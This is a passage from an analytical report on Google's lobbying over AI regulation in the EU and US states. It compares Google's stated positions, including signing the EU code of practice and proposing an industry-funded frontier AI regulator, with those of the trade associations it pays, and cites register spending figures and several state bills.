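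The method's main weakness is that it starts from the changes the Commission proposed and matches them to lobbyists who wanted them, leaving out requests the Commission ignored, such as a higher computing threshold. Dozens of companies and associations asked for many changes, so some of their requests would match almost any proposal to loosen the law.

Late technical standards are a good alternative explanation for the delay. Companies rely on these standards to turn the Act's general requirements into engineering and management steps. DigitalEurope, citing a November 2025 report from the European standards committee responsible, said that only a few would be ready by mid-2026 and several not until late 2026 or 2027. Many governments had also missed an August 2025 deadline to name their enforcement authorities. DigitalEurope wanted the delay, but officials had seen the same problem. In early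 June 2025, before CCIA Europe called for a halt, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said that the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready.

Matching text therefore does not prove influence. Lobbyists and officials may respond to the same problem in the same way, and lobbyists may ask for changes they know officials already favor. A draft that changed after a company's request would be stronger evidence, as would an official's account of why it changed.

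Late standards, however, gave the Commission no reason to end registration. DOT Europe's request is a more plausible source of that change, although the Commission was also trying to cut paperwork across EU law. European governments faced the same lobbying. In August 2025, for example, Google sent the German government its own proposals on data protection. The Commission would probably have proposed some delay without the American companies, but their associations may well have helped to broaden the package.

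Evidence about access to officials supports that view better than the matching text does. The Commission held five "reality check" workshops while preparing its proposals. According to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), 114 of the 138 participants were companies and nine were civil society organizations, so officials heard far more about the costs of the rules than about the people they protect. The two campaign groups do not blame technology companies for every change, and attribute the weaker limits on automated decisions in data protection law mainly to insurers.

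DigitalEurope (2026) disputed its place in the analysis. It said that large technology companies make up a small part of its membership, that each member has one vote, and that all corporate members pay the same fee. Its February paper partly supports this, with long passages on machinery, medical devices and radio equipment. The Business and Human Rights Centre, a nonprofit that publishes companies' replies to such criticism, invited Google to respond, but Google did not, according to the centre's *EU*.

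### Declared lobbying budgets

Lobbying organizations declare their budgets, interests and memberships in the EU Transparency Register, which gives a rough idea of the money involved. According to LobbyControl's 2026 report, the 23 largest technology lobbyists declared annual spending of €73 million, up 57.8% since 2020. In October 2025, Kroet reported €151 million for the whole technology industry.

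Google's declared lobbying budget rose by €1 million in the year to May 2026. SOMO puts the combined 2025 spending of Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million. The other four account for about €31 million of that, so Google probably spent a little over €4 million, less than half of Meta's €10 million. The US Chamber of Commerce declares €3 million for its EU lobbying across all industries.

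These figures have serious limits. Organizations declare their spending in bands, without separating AI from other subjects, and LobbyControl generally uses the lower end of each band. The register is voluntary, with no fines for wrong entries. LobbyControl suspects that many companies declare too little, but the complaints it and Corporate Europe Observatory made about suspicious entries in 2025 led to €48 million in corrections, of which about €45 million were reductions or removals. LobbyControl has since excluded 16 implausibly high entries from its totals.

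In the first half of 2025, Google's lobbyists took part in 35 of the 146 meetings that large technology companies held with senior European Commission staff, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*. AI came up in 58 of the 146 meetings.

### Google and the code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose models allows the easiest comparison between Google's own conduct and CCIA Europe's. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected that the large companies had "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", as Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by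 digital giants to water down ambitions* reported.

In May 2025, CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, ITI and six other associations joined BSA in asking for a much simpler code. Their statement, EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), objected to compulsory outside involvement in risk assessments, complex reporting, and copyright measures they thought went beyond the Act. BSA's signature shows that companies outside Google's associations shared these complaints.

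CCIA Europe was still unhappy with the final version of July 10. Its *AI Act* (2025) acknowledged that the safety measures were clearer but called them "overly prescriptive", particularly on external evaluations. It said the copyright section had become worse, with new rules on handling complaints and specific requirements for search engines. The search requirements would affect Google more than almost any other CCIA member. CCIA Europe also warned that "signatories remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories".

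IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the Act, as saying, "Model providers obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code."

Google announced on July 30 that it would sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that the company accepted the code without opting out of any measure. It therefore took on the evaluations and copyright rules that CCIA Europe had criticized three weeks earlier. Engadget's *Google will sign EU's AI Code of Practice* reported that Google's announcement described the final version as an improvement. Google's Kent Walker still had concerns about copyright, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets, according to China Daily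 (2025).

Google and CCIA Europe shared some objections but judged the code differently overall. Google had a practical reason to sign despite its doubts, because the Act would bind it either way and the code offered more certainty about how to comply. Google had also taken a friendlier tone toward the Act itself. *Transparency in Europe*, a Google policy page from November 2024, welcomed "proportional, risk-based regulations such as the EU AI Act", whereas CCIA Europe described the Act as "rushed through political negotiations". Meta, also a CCIA member, refused to sign, a decision much more in line with CCIA Europe's criticism than Google's was.

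## Whether the groups speak for Google

Google signed a European code of practice that CCIA Europe had criticized three weeks earlier, and it is still a CCIA member. There are three main explanations for why an association and one of its largest members can differ like this.

Google says that membership in a group is not endorsement and that it respects the "independence and agency" of associations to shape their own agendas. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress also say that their members have no vote on policy. The best argument that the groups are independent is that Google shares every one of them with its rivals, since a company that wanted a mouthpiece would be unlikely to share one with Amazon and Meta.

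Watchdogs regard the groups as proxies that let Google oppose popular measures without doing so in its own name. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* (May 2023) makes the fullest version of this argument, about child safety laws. Google was promising children "a safer experience online" while groups it funded opposed such laws in several states. NetChoice sued to block California's law, and CCIA, Chamber of Progress and the US Chamber of Commerce filed briefs in support. Chamber of Progress also urged Connecticut not to copy California's law, citing NetChoice's constitutional challenge to it.

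At a Maryland hearing that March, Carl Szabo, then NetChoice's general counsel, introduced himself as a parent and lifelong resident of the state. When a senator objected that he had not mentioned his employer, Szabo replied, "I don't work for Big Tech." That was misleading, but it was NetChoice's conduct and not necessarily Google's. The contrast between Google's promises and the groups' lobbying is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can want children to be safe and still think a particular law is unconstitutional. Google did not always stay out of sight, since it registered under its own name to lobby on New Jersey's bill.

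The remaining account, common in academic work on business lobbying, is that associations need to keep their members. An association speaks up where its members agree and stays silent or vague where they differ, because angering a large member could mean losing its dues. On this account, NetChoice's positions on state AI laws resemble Google's because Amazon and Meta want much the same thing.

All three accounts can explain a letter in which CCIA asks for something Google also wants. They differ over who makes and pays for such decisions, which is hard to check because dues are mostly secret and board minutes are private. A better test is how a group acts when its members' interests diverge. A proxy would rarely work against Google. An independent group would do so fairly often, and Google would have little reason to hide its disagreement. A group looking for common ground would stay silent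 when its biggest members disagreed.

### A browser privacy bill in California

The best-documented case of Google working through other organizations concerns web browsers, not AI. California's AB 566, introduced in 2025, required browsers to offer a setting that automatically sends websites a request not to share a user's personal information with third parties. Google makes Chrome, the most widely used browser, but took no public position on the bill.

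Google opposed AB 566 privately. According to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially*, Google emailed small business owners that April, warning that the bill would "hurt your ability to use online ads to reach customers". It asked them to sign a petition from the Connected Commerce Council, a lobbying group that lists Google and Amazon as funders. One recipient lived in Rhode Island. Josh Lowenthal, the bill's author, did not know about the emails until a reporter asked him. Google had used the same tactic in 2024 against a similar bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed.

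Google also reported paying the California Chamber of Commerce almost $100,000 and TechNet $2,500 to lobby in 2025. Both groups openly opposed AB 566. Given these filings, Google's ban on "political expenditures" almost certainly does not cover lobbying.

The emails show that Google fought a bill while keeping its name off the petition, which is what the watchdogs accuse it of. The payments are weaker evidence. Google had registered to lobby on 17 California bills that year, and the chamber would not say what the money was for. Sean McMorris of California Common Cause, which campaigns for open government, asked, "If it's not for (AB566), then what was it for?" It may have been for the other 16 bills. The chamber represents businesses of all kinds and might well have opposed a new mandate without any payment from Google. For TechNet, $2,500 is too little to explain anything it did. The Connected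 Commerce Council, whose name Google most clearly borrowed, is not one of the six associations.

It is also unclear whether the campaign worked. Lowenthal said his office never received the small businesses' signatures. Before the final vote, he delayed the bill's effective date until 2027 and added liability protections for browser companies, after what he called input from "colleagues and stakeholders". Newsom signed the bill in October 2025.

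Google stated a public position on only one of the 17 bills, a bill that would have required online age verification. For the other 16, people could only guess Google's position from those of the groups it paid.

### The 2026 chatbot bills

In early 2026, by contrast, Google supported state legislation under its own name. Six states were considering chatbot bills that closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed. The bills generally required chatbots to remind users that they are not human, avoid responses that encourage suicidal thoughts, and follow stricter rules for minors. According to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, Google backed the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona.

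Critics objected to changes from the Oregon model:

- Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots that sit inside another service, which could let Google and Meta avoid the rules for some of their most popular chatbots.
- The most restrictive bills let only the state attorney general enforce the rules, so a harmed user could not sue.
- The extra protections for children often depended on what the company knew. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and Arizona's covered only minors with accounts.

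Jai Jaisimha, a cofounder of the Transparency Coalition, called the wording on children a "technical loophole", because a company could have good reason to think a user was a child and still escape the duty. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared legislators would believe they had fixed the problem.

Chamber of Progress criticized the Hawaii wording for the opposite reason. It argued that the rule might force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about people's online behavior. Google therefore supported a bill that one of its associations criticized, which is some evidence that the group doesn't simply repeat Google's views. But if legislators had accepted the group's criticism, they would probably have loosened the bill further, and Google had little to lose from that.

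Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project described a familiar method in which lobbyists supply the text of a bill and "use proxy groups to manufacture the appearance of local support". The similar exemptions suggest a common source, though nobody has shown that Google wrote them. Her description of proxy groups does not fit Hawaii well, because Chamber of Progress was criticizing the bill there. Koustubh Bagchi, the group's vice president, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" in its work with lawmakers. He evidently knew a lot about Google's lobbying, even if the group and Google did not coordinate their positions.

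According to the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), four of the six bills became law, in Hawaii, Colorado, Georgia and Idaho. Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill, and Nebraska enacted chatbot rules through a different bill, LB 525.

### Google's plan for frontier AI

In June 2026, Google set out its own position on frontier models in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. Its central proposal is a private, industry-funded regulator that could write and enforce binding rules, supervised by a federal agency that could overrule it. Google cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which works this way under the Securities and Exchange Commission, as one example. The new body's board would include both independent directors and industry representatives.

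Membership would start with companies whose models pass the threshold of 10^26 computing operations, until the government or the regulator replaced it with a test of what models can do. Each company would publish a safety framework covering its risk thresholds, its security and its plans for serious incidents. Every year, outside auditors would check whether the company had followed its own framework, which Google calls a "procedural" audit. Audits of the models themselves would begin once there were agreed technical standards. The auditors' reports would go to the regulator in confidence, after the company had a chance to address the findings.

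In a podcast interview, Google's Kent Walker called this "light-touch regulation" (Frazier and Walker, *Scaling Laws*, 2026). In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026), Gondwe worried about the regulator's independence, because the companies it oversees would fund it, supply much of its expertise and sit on its board. He wanted public-interest members to hold a majority and the regulator to publish summaries of the audits. These objections are serious, because confidential reports to a partly industry-run board would give outsiders little information.

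Even so, Google was offering to accept audits, which CCIA opposed within weeks. In a July 1 letter, CCIA and the Software and Information Industry Association (CCIA and SIIA, 2026) asked Massachusetts to drop a proposal for annual independent audits of large frontier developers. They argued that "no credible or standardized ecosystem currently exists" for such audits and asked for a study first, as CCIA had done in Illinois. Google had written that "well-established professional audit organizations" could do its procedural audits in the near term.

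CCIA and SIIA named Connecticut as a model alongside Virginia, citing SB 5. Less than two months earlier, CCIA had asked Governor Lamont to veto that bill.

Audits are not the only subject on which Google's paper conflicts with what its associations told legislators in 2026:

| Subject | Google's proposal for federal law | Its associations on state bills |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audits | Outside auditors check developers against their own safety frameworks | CCIA: study first, because auditors and standards are missing |
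| Watermarks | Require them for generative AI services | Chamber of Progress: the technology is too immature to require |
| Telling users a chatbot is not human | Require persistent disclaimers and regular reminders to protect children | CCIA: users will learn to ignore hourly reminders |
| Suicide and self-harm | Require chatbots to pause and show crisis resources | CCIA: a duty to detect suicidal thinking could lead to continuous monitoring |

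Part of the difference is that Google was describing a national law, while the associations were trying to stop state laws. But if a duty to detect suicidal users leads to constant monitoring, it will do so whether Connecticut or Congress imposes it. Either Google and its associations disagree on these points, or the associations were using arguments that their largest members do not find very convincing.

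Google and NetChoice agree much more on everyday AI. Google says the federal government does not need new regimes that duplicate existing law, and NetChoice made the same argument in Connecticut. NetChoice has also told federal consumer protection regulators that the technical documents model developers already publish for business customers sufficiently explain a model's limits. It wants the company that sells a product to consumers to be responsible for informing them. That position concerns consumer disclosure, not safety audits, so it does not directly contradict Google's plan.

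### The state laws Google says it supported

Google also says in the paper that it has "supported U.S. state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks" and other measures such as incident reporting. It does not name any of the bills. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, lists California, New York and Illinois as states with laws of this kind.

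At least one of Google's associations opposed each of three state AI laws that require incident reporting, a measure Google says it favors. Chamber of Progress opposed California's SB 53, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. NetChoice opposed New York's RAISE Act, and CCIA asked for a veto of Illinois's SB 315. The associations may have objected mainly to other parts of the bills.

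If Google supported any of these laws, it was also paying a group that lobbied against that law. Google may have meant other bills that never passed. If it wanted credit for supporting regulation, it could easily have named the bills. Until it does, its claim is weak evidence that it supported any.

A company can also support some state laws while wanting Congress to override others. In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* listed Google among the companies pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Chamber of Progress was making the same case against state rules.

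### When the companies disagree

Illinois's SB 315, which became law on July 6, is the first state AI law to require independent auditors, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (Governing, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement in the RAISE Act, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

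OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and a trade organization for other AI companies opposed it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*. Google did not immediately answer a request for comment, while CCIA, an association it pays, asked for a veto. This looks like the pattern the watchdogs describe, but Google itself proposed annual audits in the same month that CCIA sent its request. CCIA may have been speaking for other members, or Google may have wanted audits only under a federal regulator that it would help to run.

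Google took a side openly in Massachusetts, where by September the Senate wanted outside evaluators to test frontier models for catastrophic risks every four months. The leading developers were divided again, but this time OpenAI was with Google, as the headline of The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* indicates. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* adds that OpenAI asked the state to consider annual audits like those in Illinois.

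Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter's summary of The Information's story. CCIA had made nearly the same point in July about the earlier proposal. This does not show that either copied the other, since Google had already argued in June that tests of the models themselves should wait for standards. But Google opposed this safety measure under its own name, even though CCIA was available to do it.

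Members of the same association are more clearly split over app stores. Meta wants app stores to check users' ages, which would move much of the burden from its social networks to Apple and Google. Apple and Google have resisted. Texas passed such a law in 2025, and in October CCIA, which represents all three companies, sued to block it.

CCIA therefore sided with Google and Apple against Meta, although an association that avoids dividing its members would be expected to stay out. But CCIA also opposes age checks for social media, including Meta's platforms, so it could have sued Texas to be consistent, without Google asking it to.

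### A way to measure the difference

The think tank InfluenceMap scores companies' own lobbying on climate policy separately from that of the associations they belong to. *Alphabet*, a profile in its LobbyMap database with a summary from the third quarter of 2024, gives Google 80% for its own lobbying and 61% for its associations.

InfluenceMap collects evidence from company websites, disclosures, government consultations, media reports and statements by chief executives. It uses this evidence to score companies on questions such as whether they support renewable energy rules and whether their positions match the findings of the UN's climate science panel. It found that Google strongly supports climate policy but belongs to several groups that lobby against it, including the US Chamber of Commerce. It also criticized Google for leaving the US Chamber and the California Chamber out of a climate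 disclosure, although a Google executive sat on the California Chamber's board.

The two scores show that the associations lobby differently from Google, but not why. Google campaigns for clean electricity, so it would have little reason to use the US Chamber as a proxy against climate rules. It more likely tolerates the Chamber's climate lobbying because it values the Chamber's other work. The same gap on AI would be harder to interpret, because Google could benefit from weaker rules while asking for stronger ones.

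Nobody appears to have published equivalent scores for AI lobbying. One obstacle is that there is no agreed standard for a good AI law, whereas climate researchers can measure a position against established science and the Paris Agreement. Researchers could avoid that problem by recording only whether Google and each association supported or opposed the same bill. They would still need to know Google's position, which they would have found for one of 17 bills in California in 2025.
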